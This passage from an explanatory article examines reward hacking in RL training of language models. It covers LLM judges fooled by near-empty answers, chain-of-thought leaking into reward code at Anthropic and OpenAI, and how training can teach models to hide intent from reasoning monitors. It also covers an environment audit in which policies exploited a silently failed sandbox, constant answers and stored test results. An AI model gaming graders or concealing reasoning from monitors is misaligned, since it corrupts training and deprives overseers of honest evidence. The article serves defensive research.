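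To find out why, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score until about step 450 on DeepscaleR. Then the reward jumped, and GPT-4o's score eventually fell steeply. The two scores diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on science, where the gap reached about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 55.6 in the table comes from before the collapse, so reporting only the best checkpoint would have hidden most of the decline.

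The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In one case the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy wrote only "{". The judge accepted this answer. Its written reasoning treated the bracket as a set containing 0.3, and treated that set as equivalent to the number.

Huang and colleagues then tested judges on 13 kinds of deliberately bad answers to 471 questions. The small judge accepted an average of 12.3% of these answers before fine-tuning and 18.8% after. Some other judges accepted answers that addressed the judge instead of the question. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of answers that only claimed to be correct and gave a vague justification.

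The original small judge accepted 23.6% of single-symbol answers in this test, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the other run, in which the same starting model found the same exploit. Chance may have contributed to the difference. The prompts also differed. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, while the original judge's prompt left it out and included instructions to reject nonsense. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

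### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the work in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." another 3%. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

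They then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers to questions from five benchmarks. The answers included a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table compares the results with accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human labels. The worst case is the highest rate for any one answer on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty answers accepted | Worst case |
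|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the repaired judge) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen accepts more than four times as many near-empty ones. GPT-4o still accepts 14.6% of the near-empty answers, so its scores in Huang and colleagues' curves may count some of the policy's nonsense as correct. If so, the true gap was larger than the one they measured.

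### Why the validation set contained no such answers

Zhao and colleagues also measured how well language-model judges agreed with people on 500 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote. The prompt asked that model for a thought process and then a final answer, and a model that follows such a prompt rarely stops after two words. The judge Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people on this set with a kappa of 0.88.

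Suppose the untrained policy writes a near-empty answer once in 5,000 attempts. A set of 500 validation answers would have about a 90% chance of including none, so a small test can easily miss them, as it can the level-25 branch in Dota 2. But the collapsed run's 120,000 rollouts (four per question) would have included about 24 even if the policy had never changed. At the start, a judge that accepted 70% of near-empty answers would lose only 0.014 percentage points of accuracy because of them. By the end of the run, nearly all answers were near-empty and the judge accepted about 90% of them, so its accuracy on the policy's answers was only about 10%.

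A policy gains reward by switching to a near-empty answer only if the judge accepts that answer more often than the policy solves the problems. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of the school-level problems in GSM8K. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B gets 88.2% of these right, so it would lose reward by switching to the phrase. On problems from the AIME, a hard math competition, GPT-4o accepted the phrase 15.3% of the time, while the same policy solved 0.3% of the 2024 problems. The 15.3% figure also covers older AIME problems, which are probably easier. A policy can therefore gain the most from exploiting a judge on the hardest tasks, even if the judge accepts near-empty answers least often there.

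### Repairing the judge

Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault by adding near-empty answers to a judge's training data. They started from 160,000 ordinary answers that another group had used to train Multi-sub RM. They then sampled 20,000 of the questions that went with those answers, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. A typical example is just a statement that the solution will find the mode and the median. None of these sentences was among the ten test answers.

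Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples produced Master-RM-7B, which accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers. The added sentences account for only a small part of the drop from Qwen2.5-7B's 12.6%, since Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on the same ordinary data without them, accepted 1.1%. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, had labelled that ordinary data, evidently well enough to train a judge more robust than itself. The additions mattered most on one set of open-ended questions, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Agreement with people stayed about the same, at 0.90 compared with 0.91.

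A list of banned phrases would be a weaker repair, because similar phrases can also fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to those they already had, and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the GSM8K problems. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was also unreliable. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

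Removing the question from the judge's prompt lowered acceptance rates much more in mathematics than on the open-ended questions. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the answer key with their own solution instead of the policy's answer. If so, judges should accept more near-empty answers on problems they can solve. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 do accept more on GSM8K than on the harder AIME, but Llama-3-70B and Claude 4 accept fewer.

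The missing question may also explain why Huang and colleagues found that the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of single-symbol answers. They left the question out of their prompt and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. In another task, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that had to find unsupported claims without seeing the source text. Removing the question raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and bad answers) from 0.645 to 0.790, although the researchers had predicted a fall. However, a judge of open-ended answers often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

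Zhao and colleagues did not use their repaired judge in training. Gupta and Joshi describe later work by Li and colleagues, called AdvJudge-Zero, that did train with a repaired judge. Before the repair, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that the judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned it to reject them. The average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses they had seen on two datasets recurred. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases.

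These experiments used models that are now old, and the acceptance rates may be quite different for the best judges of late 2026. Somewhat newer judges do have trouble with answers that look finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish agents that had completed a task from agents that only claimed to have done so, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result on one benchmark, 0.64. On another, GPT-4o scored 0.394, and only 0.537 even when told that an agent cannot change anything by only sending requests to read data. The study did not train agents on these verdicts, so it does not show how far a policy would exploit them.

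### Combining rules and judges

Rules are sometimes more accurate than judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the errors were random, correct answers would earn an average of 0.90 more reward than wrong ones with the rule checker and 0.50 more with the judge. But on the science questions, the Hugging Face checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, so the difference could be at most 0.47. In training runs with each kind of evaluator, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong judge matters most when the answers are hard to check.

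A hybrid like Huang and colleagues' saves computing time because most correct answers never reach the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar system, TinyV, scored 2.6 to 2.8 points higher than rules alone and took 6% more time per training step. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, whose graders the company is now retiring, also let developers combine text comparison, code and model judges in one reward.

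But a hybrid of this kind accepts any answer that either part accepts. The rules reject a lone "{", so it goes to the judge, and the hybrid is no safer against that answer than the judge alone. The collapse with the fine-tuned judge happened in such a hybrid. To protect the judge, the rules would also have to reject some answers without sending them to the judge, such as an answer with no number when the question asks for one. A policy could still write a number with gibberish around it, and the added rule could bring back some of the false rejections that the judge was there to prevent.

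The type of judge matters too. Huang and colleagues ran another hybrid with xVerify-3B, a judge fine-tuned to give its verdict directly, without written reasoning. Over 550 steps, the training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's score by more than 0.004. The policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.3% for rules alone. Huang and colleagues recommend direct verdicts because bad answers can steer a judge's written reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, since the judges that Zhao and colleagues fooled most easily also answered only yes or no. Those judges were general-purpose models, while xVerify and Multi-sub RM were fine-tuned to give direct verdicts. Combining fine-tuning with direct verdicts looks promising, though the evidence from training is a single run.

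Another approach helps the judge find faults. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team has one model, Alice, propose a solution and then debate it with a second model, Bob. The judge reads the debate before deciding whether Alice was right, and that decision is the reward. After training, the developers use only Alice's first answer. The team reports less reward hacking than when the judge scores Alice's solution directly.

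### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Large differences in a judge's accuracy do seem to affect training. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Plesner and colleagues found that a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge stalled at a reward of 0.704, whereas one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871.

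Smaller differences in accuracy are much less useful for predicting training results. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but added only 0.8 points when its developers used it as a reward. They also cite a judge working from checklists that did worse than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. Even a judge above the 92% threshold can fail, as did the one in the "Thought Process:" run, which scored 94.3% on ordinary answers.

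## Reward code that read reasoning it was meant to ignore

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some of their reward code had received the models' written reasoning, which both companies meant to keep out of the score. The reward model for the story questions had the opposite fault, because it received too little of its task.

### Why developers leave the reasoning unscored

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is part of the rollout, but developers often want the evaluator to score only the answer or actions that follow it.

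Developers leave a model's reasoning unscored so that they can use it as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In one experiment, OpenAI gave a monitor the reasoning, actions and outputs of an agent that had to make a code repository pass its unit tests. The agent discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly all its training environments, and the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

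Scoring the reasoning can make it less reliable as evidence of reward hacking. Suppose a policy can pass the tests by fixing the bug, hard-coding the expected outputs without mentioning it, or hard-coding them after writing down that it plans to. A grader that sees only the test results gives all three a 1, while one that also reads the reasoning gives the third a 0. Training with the second grader makes the admitted hack rarer, but it reinforces the unmentioned hack as strongly as the real fix. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's finding that optimising the reasoning directly may improve performance in the short run but "can cause a model to hide its intent".

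Even a small deduction for something in the reasoning can have a large effect. Suppose eight rollouts give equally good answers that would each score 7 out of 10, but the grader takes one point off one rollout for a remark in its reasoning. Under GRPO, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, the same as if the grader had given it zero. If the scores in the group already had a standard deviation of two points, losing one point would lower the rollout's advantage by only about 0.4.

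### Anthropic's disclosures

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card (public safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that the company still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a technical error had let the reward signal take the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

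Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, disclosed a much larger error. Some training environments had "a technical error that allowed reward code to see chains-of-thought". It affected about 8% of episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic did not say what share of their episodes. Anthropic had evidently not yet found this error when it reported the tiny leak in Opus 4.6.

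Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recounts in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that reward code could also score the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this. A reader commenting on the forum version of the post put the share of affected episodes at 7.8% for the later Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported roughly 0.1% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The corresponding risk update in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, does not mention the problem.

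### Whether the leak put pressure on the reasoning

Commenters on Redwood's post disagreed about whether the 8% mattered. One argued that the affected tasks reward only finished work, so the model's reasoning was irrelevant to the grade. Another replied that developers naturally include rules of conduct in a reward model's instructions, which would lead it to mark down a stated intention to misbehave. Even a grader that checked only for task completion might penalise a stated plan to cheat.

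Anthropic's own account partly supports the reply, because it says that preference models (reward models trained on comparisons between answers) were given the reasoning in some cases, though not how many. Simple programs can have the same problem. A checker that accepts the right number anywhere in the text, like the lenient method in the GSM8K experiment, would reward a model that mentions that number in its reasoning but gives a different answer.

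Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview, but thought some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets was plausible. After the smaller leak in Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran several tests for lost *monitorability*, which is roughly how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning.

One test asked models to follow an instruction in their reasoning, such as never using a certain word, while they answered difficult exam questions. A model that can do this could also leave out what a monitor needs, so it is reassuring that Opus 4.8 was among the worst at it. Obedience peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, then fell in Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If the comment's 7.8% is right, Opus 4.7 had almost the same exposure as Mythos Preview, so exposure alone does not explain the peak.

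*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a set of evaluations and a score for tracking how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. Anthropic used the paper's mathematics and physics questions, which have only a few known routes to the answer, and counted how often the reasoning behind a correct answer mentioned one of them. Opus 4.8 did about as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic also retrained the base model on either the original reasoning or a paraphrase of it. The two versions performed very similarly in mathematics, so the exact wording probably did not carry a hidden code. But a model that had only learned to leave out awkward remarks could have passed both tests.

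SHADE-Arena tests this concern more directly. An agent must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that can read its reasoning. At the highest effort setting, Mythos Preview mentioned the side task in its reasoning in roughly 21% of rollouts, compared with roughly 99% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All three models were trained with the same error, so the error alone was not enough to make a model omit the side task this often. However, the measure is unstable. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported 26% for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark.

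### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake, having shown Redwood an early draft. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some training runs, the graders, which are language models whose scores feed into the reward, had access to the policy's chain of thought. OpenAI found this by scanning earlier runs with a system it had built to detect such grading automatically. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of rollouts.

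OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores. The monitorability score from Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tracked did not change substantially.

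Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare or too small for these measurements to detect.

Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, the policy mentions a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowers the score only there. That would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

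of all rollouts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives ten times this figure, apparently by mistake.) The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore the monitorability score, stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share why. Redwood put the chance that the error had made the models suppress signs of misalignment at perhaps 3%.

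Comparing graders would not reveal such an effect. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If the two graders without access disagreed on 3% of rollouts, an extra 1% caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 1% of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion tokens. That is plausibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

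OpenAI's experiments are the best answer to this argument about scale, but they tracked properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. A rare behavior, such as admitting bad intentions once in a thousand rollouts, might change at a different rate. Redwood proposed a more sensitive measurement: the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This is close to the quantity that matters in GRPO.

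Redwood also cautioned against focusing only on accidental grading of reasoning. Training on outputs can change the reasoning too, and new models often learn from the transcripts of older ones, whose reasoning may already be less informative. These influences could easily outweigh a leak in 1.5% of rollouts.

### Why ordinary checks missed it

In these cases, the rule that reward code should ignore reasoning held on most paths from a rollout to its reward, but it failed on paths whose input nobody had checked for reasoning text. A normal test of an evaluator, which submits right and wrong answers and compares the scores, would not reveal the leak, because the evaluator could still score every answer correctly. The reward curve would not reveal it either. The curve is unchanged if the grader ignores the reasoning, and if the grader penalises certain remarks, the policy learns to leave them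 out and the reward rises, as it should in a healthy run.

Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between prompts and rewards, and it fixed many problems. But an environment with neither flaw can still pass the wrong text to its grader.

Redwood criticised Anthropic mainly for letting the error recur. It argued that after the first leak in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process so that at least this kind of mistake could not happen again. Redwood speculated that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that all of them followed this rule. It estimated that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch it should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood conceded that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos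 Preview relied little on readable reasoning, so these lapses may be weak evidence of how carefully Anthropic handles more central safeguards.

Redwood suggested inspecting the exact input to the reward function in 100 random rollouts. If a fault affects a fraction p of rollouts, the chance that the sample misses it is (1 − p)^100, so this check would probably catch a common fault but could miss a rare one.

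| Model | Rollouts affected | Chance that 100 random rollouts include none |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Opus 4.6 (first error) | under 0.01% | over 99% |

If someone had told the inspector to look for reasoning, the inspection would almost certainly have caught the 8% error. It would probably have caught the 1.5% error too, but missed the two smallest. A small leak may still be harmful. The first error in Opus 4.6 came late in training and involved requests related to misuse, where a grader is especially likely to object to what the reasoning contains.

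### A test for every reward path

As with the level-25 penalty, a direct test is more efficient than random sampling. If an environment always passes on the reasoning, a single rollout from it reveals the fault. A developer can therefore test each path once and let the computer do the reading:

```python
MARK = "canary-81f3"

def test_reward_path(path):
    rollout = path.example_rollout()
    rollout.reasoning = MARK + " I will fake the result. " + MARK
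    assert MARK not in path.evaluator_input(rollout)
```

The test replaces the reasoning with text that has an unusual string at both ends, in case the code shortens the text. It fails if that string appears in what the evaluator receives. One commenter on Redwood's post pointed out that software teams routinely run tests like this automatically before they deploy new code. To cover code paths that nobody remembers, the training system should not start with any environment that has no passing test, and the tests should cover retries and fallback graders.

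Searching for a string won't detect reasoning that another program has summarised or reworded first. Redwood's second suggestion covers this case. It involves changing only the reasoning in a sample of rollouts, scoring them again, and checking whether the reward changes. A language-model grader may give slightly different scores each time, so each version needs to be scored several times. The replacement text matters too, because a grader might ignore random words in the reasoning but penalise an admission of cheating.

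Neither check helps when a model does part of its thinking in the answer, as Redwood says Anthropic's models sometimes do, because the evaluator has to read the answer. For everything else, the developer can list the fields each evaluator must receive and the fields it must not, and test both lists together. Testing for the required fields would have caught the missing stories.

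## An audit of 147 training environments during one run

Anthropic checked its environments before training but missed reward code that could read the model's reasoning. General Reasoning, a company that builds and hosts training environments, also audited its environments before a large run in 2026, then kept auditing them while the policy trained. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that the company made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run, in addition to changes to software that all the environments shared.

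### The run and its audits

The policy, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and learned to work as an organisation. One copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight more as specialists, which shared files and a message board. Every agent was trained on the same reward, the organisation's total. The run lasted 200 steps, and the time limit for a rollout rose from two hours to just over five. Most environments used groups of 16 rollouts and computed advantages relative to the group, as in GRPO.

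Of the 147 environments, 48 concerned software, 22 science and education, 21 finance and 13 games. Some required a proof or a bug fix, while others required a whole database server or compiler, which hidden tests then scored. General Reasoning had built most of the environments and took the rest from public collections, nearly all of which caused problems.

Every one to three days, the auditors extracted between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from the training logs, with every tool result, reward and error. They ran four kinds of check:

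- They looked for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final grades. Since an organisation's reward is a total, grading a second submission could pay for the same work twice.
- They counted the sessions lost to crashes and other faults in the environment.
- They searched commands and replies for warning signs, such as an agent reading the grader's files or a reply that resembled the reference solution.
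- They looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits, and checked what it really did.

Ten thousand sessions spread evenly across 147 environments is about 68 per environment. A fault that affects 1% of an environment's sessions has a 50% chance of being absent from all 68, but only a 0.1% chance of being absent from 680. Reading the three highest-scoring sessions is a good way to catch exploits, because an exploit that scores higher than honest work will be among them if it occurs in the batch.

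A correct program that wrongly scores zero will never be among the best sessions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models trained at larger scale, describes an audit that checks for both false rejections like this one and false acceptances. A coding agent attempts each task four times. A second agent judges the attempts against the task description and compares its verdicts with the rewards. Disagreements point to possible errors of either kind.

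### What needed fixing

The table counts the repositories with at least one fix of each kind. Many had several kinds.

| Fault | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Replies to the agent revealed the reference answer or hidden test names | 60 |
| Crashes, stalls or limits ended sessions | 49 |
| Repeat submissions were graded again | 48 |
| Wrong grades or impossible tasks | 34 |
| Agents interfered with one another's files or grading | 24 |
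| Input that earned no grade ended the session | 24 |
| Honest work was blocked, or results were hidden | 23 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A program "written from scratch" relied on existing software | 15 |
| The solution could be recovered from the environment | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, such as passive play | 11 |
| A language-model grader failed to give a usable verdict | 11 |
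| Faulty task lists | 3 |
| A program contained stored answers to the tests | 2 |

These counts do not show how many rollouts each fault affected. The 48 for repeat submissions is just the number of environments that adopted a shared safeguard. Agents probably interfere with each other more often in an organisation of nine than in ordinary training. Some of the wrong grades, though, came from swapped arguments, a mistake that Open-R1's mathematics checker also contained.

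Zarov and colleagues write that many of these kinds of fault were first found in rollouts, not in code review. This is good evidence that checks before launch were insufficient here, but much weaker evidence about the harm the faults did, because it comes from one developer's report on its own run. The model's average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, but there was no comparison run on unrepaired environments to show what the score would have been without the fixes.

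The way the run chose environments could also have magnified some faults. It favoured environments whose average reward was changing quickly in either direction, because change may be a sign of learning. But reward also jumps when the policy discovers an exploit, and drops when a developer removes it. Under the published formula, the largest single jump that counts multiplies the sampling weight of an otherwise steady environment by

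e^(0.007 × 6 / 0.1) = e^0.42 ≈ 1.5

Here 0.007 is the weight of the newest change in a running average, 6 is the limit on that change's size in standard deviations, and 0.1 sets how strongly the sampler responds. The effect fades over roughly 140 steps. A policy could therefore get extra practice in the same environments where it had begun to exploit the evaluator.

### A jail that never started

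In one family of environments, the model must write a system from scratch in a given language. The evaluator was meant to run the submitted program in a jail, which keeps the program from reaching other software on the machine. In one of these environments, the auditors found a database server, supposedly written in Rust, that only started another server written in Python.

The jail should have prevented this, but it had never worked. The tool that creates it fails when an administrator account runs it on General Reasoning's platform, and the evaluator used such an account. Each time the jail failed to start, the evaluator silently ran the program outside it, with administrator rights and access to every file.

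Like Open-R1's default score for unreadable answer keys, this was a fallback written in case something went wrong. Testing the evaluator on good and bad servers would not have revealed it, because an honest server gets the same score with or without a jail. A developer has to submit a program that tries to reach something outside the jail and confirm that the program fails. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs sandboxes for training and takes a similar precaution. Before every grading, a probe inside the sandbox compares the actual network access, memory limit, user account and other conditions with the declared ones.

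When the jail fails, the evaluator now records the failure in the result's metadata, where an audit can find it. General Reasoning rejected having the evaluator stop with an error because the agents have administrator rights in the sandbox. An agent could avoid a low score by disabling the jail, which would turn every grade into an error and end the session without a grade.

The main repair was to have the evaluator check a program's source code and how it was built before running it, instead of relying on the jail. Those two things determine whether the program was written from scratch. A Rust program now may not start other programs, use language features that could hide such a step, or include libraries outside an approved set. A jail could not have caught some of the other cases. For example, one agent had copied an existing library into its own source code under a new name, so the borrowed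 code was already part of the program when it ran.

### Constant answers and the correction for chance

In another environment, the policy writes a graphics driver. Some tests have the driver compile shaders, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The driver should accept valid shaders and reject faulty ones, but the expected result was rejection in 93% of the visible shader-compile cases. A driver could therefore pass 93% of these cases by rejecting every shader.

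The three best-scoring submissions used this shortcut and scored between 0.71 and 0.76. About 80% of that came from always rejecting. The rest of their work earned only about 0.15, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. In an environment for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers, printing an error for every input earned 28.74 points, 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score.

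To correct such scores for chance, let a be the share of valid shaders that a driver accepts and b the share of faulty shaders that it rejects. With 7% valid and 93% faulty shaders, plain accuracy is 0.07a + 0.93b. General Reasoning's repairs for tasks of this kind include a statistic called Youden's J:

J = a + b − 1

The table compares five drivers on the 93/7 split. The a × b column shows another scoring rule, which one of the company's cryptography environments had used.

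| Driver | a | b | Accuracy | a × b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest but unfinished | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The driver that rejects everything would earn a higher reward than the honest, unfinished one under plain accuracy, but a lower reward under J. Any driver that ignores its input has an average J of zero. If it rejects a random share q of all shaders, then a is 1 − q and b is q, so a + b − 1 = 0.

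When the two rates are multiplied, constant answers earn no credit, but guessing by coin flip still earns a quarter of it. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a guesser would have scored about 12,200 in the cryptography environment, eight times the score of a partly finished reference program.

J is noisy when one kind of case is rare. In a test of 100 shaders with seven valid ones, each valid shader is worth 1/7 of a point and each faulty one only 1/93. A driver that guesses by coin flip then scores zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so GRPO will sometimes reinforce lucky guesses. If the hidden cases never change and the guesses depend on something fixed, such as each case's name, the same guesses will score well again. If the evaluator raises negative scores to zero, coin flips earn about 0.08 on average. Adding more valid shaders would reduce all three problems.

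Another of General Reasoning's repairs gives credit for the easy cases in proportion to success on the others. A driver that rejects everything passes none of the valid cases, so it gets no credit for rejecting the faulty ones. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long programming tasks, uses a stricter rule in its web-page layout test. An element counts only if all its layout values are correct, so a program cannot pass by always printing the value that is right for most elements.

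Some trivial answers vary with the question. One chemistry environment asks which starting materials would produce a given molecule, and its grader measured how closely the proposed materials resembled the true ones. Because a product resembles its ingredients, an answer that repeated the product scored 0.67, while genuine attempts that were wrong averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Some prediction tasks set the zero point of their scale below the result of always predicting the average, so a program that did this also scored highly.

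General Reasoning now keeps tests that require trivial programs to score about zero. In outline:

```python
def test_trivial_programs():
    for program in [always_pass, always_fail, no_output,
                    constant_answer, coin_flip, repeat_input]:
        assert mean_score(program) < 0.02
```

The first four programs are on the company's list, and the cryptography and chemistry cases suggest the other two. Such a test is quick and needs no trained policy, so it could have exposed the graphics and WebAssembly faults before the run.

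### Test programs that changed too little

In one environment, the policy's task is to write a C compiler. The sandbox deliberately included the test programs. It also included gcc, a standard C compiler, because the policy's compiler needed some of gcc's tools. One agent ran gcc on the test programs, stored the results and submitted a program that looked them up.

General Reasoning had anticipated stored answers. The evaluator also graded each submission on altered copies of the test programs, but the alterations only renamed things and changed the spacing. Take these three lines of C:

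```c
int total = 2 + 3;
int x=2+3;
int total = (2 + 0x3);
```

All three lines calculate the same number. The agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it would treat the first two as identical, but not the third, which has extra brackets and writes the 3 in another notation. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler. When the auditors made deeper changes like those in the third line, the table failed to match 98.6% of the programs.

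A more elaborate table could also ignore brackets and notation. Whenever an altered program does the same thing as the original, the stored result is still correct, and the agent only has to recognise the program. Zarov and colleagues therefore regard generating new test programs for each build as the complete fix. *Multi-step SWE* gets some of the same protection by changing the right answers. It alters account balances and limits in public tests for the Ethereum blockchain, so the agent has never seen the expected results.

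Fresh tests need a source of correct answers. For C programs, the evaluator could get them by running gcc outside the sandbox, much as KernelBench runs its PyTorch reference. The test generator also needs to cover the language well.

### Zeros that the policy did not earn

Sometimes the environment fails while the policy is working correctly. A server may stall, a file transfer may exceed a limit, or a language-model grader may reply without a verdict. The developer can retry or exclude a session that is lost, but if the environment returns a grade of 0, training treats the error as a failure by the policy.

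Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group solve an easy task, but the environment fails during one of them and returns a zero. Without the fault, the group would have no effect on training. Instead, the affected rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26 each. The group's whole learning signal comes from the fault, and it pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

Like other random errors, false zeros that strike at random mainly slow learning. They are more harmful when some ways of working trigger them more often. Imagine that a policy can test its program either on a complete dataset, which leads to a correct result 80% of the time, or on a small sample, which does so 60% of the time. If the environment wrongly returns zero in 20% of rollouts whatever the method, the average rewards are

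0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

so the complete dataset still wins. But large datasets use more memory. If the fault hits 40% of the rollouts that use the complete dataset and only 2% of the others, the averages become

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.59

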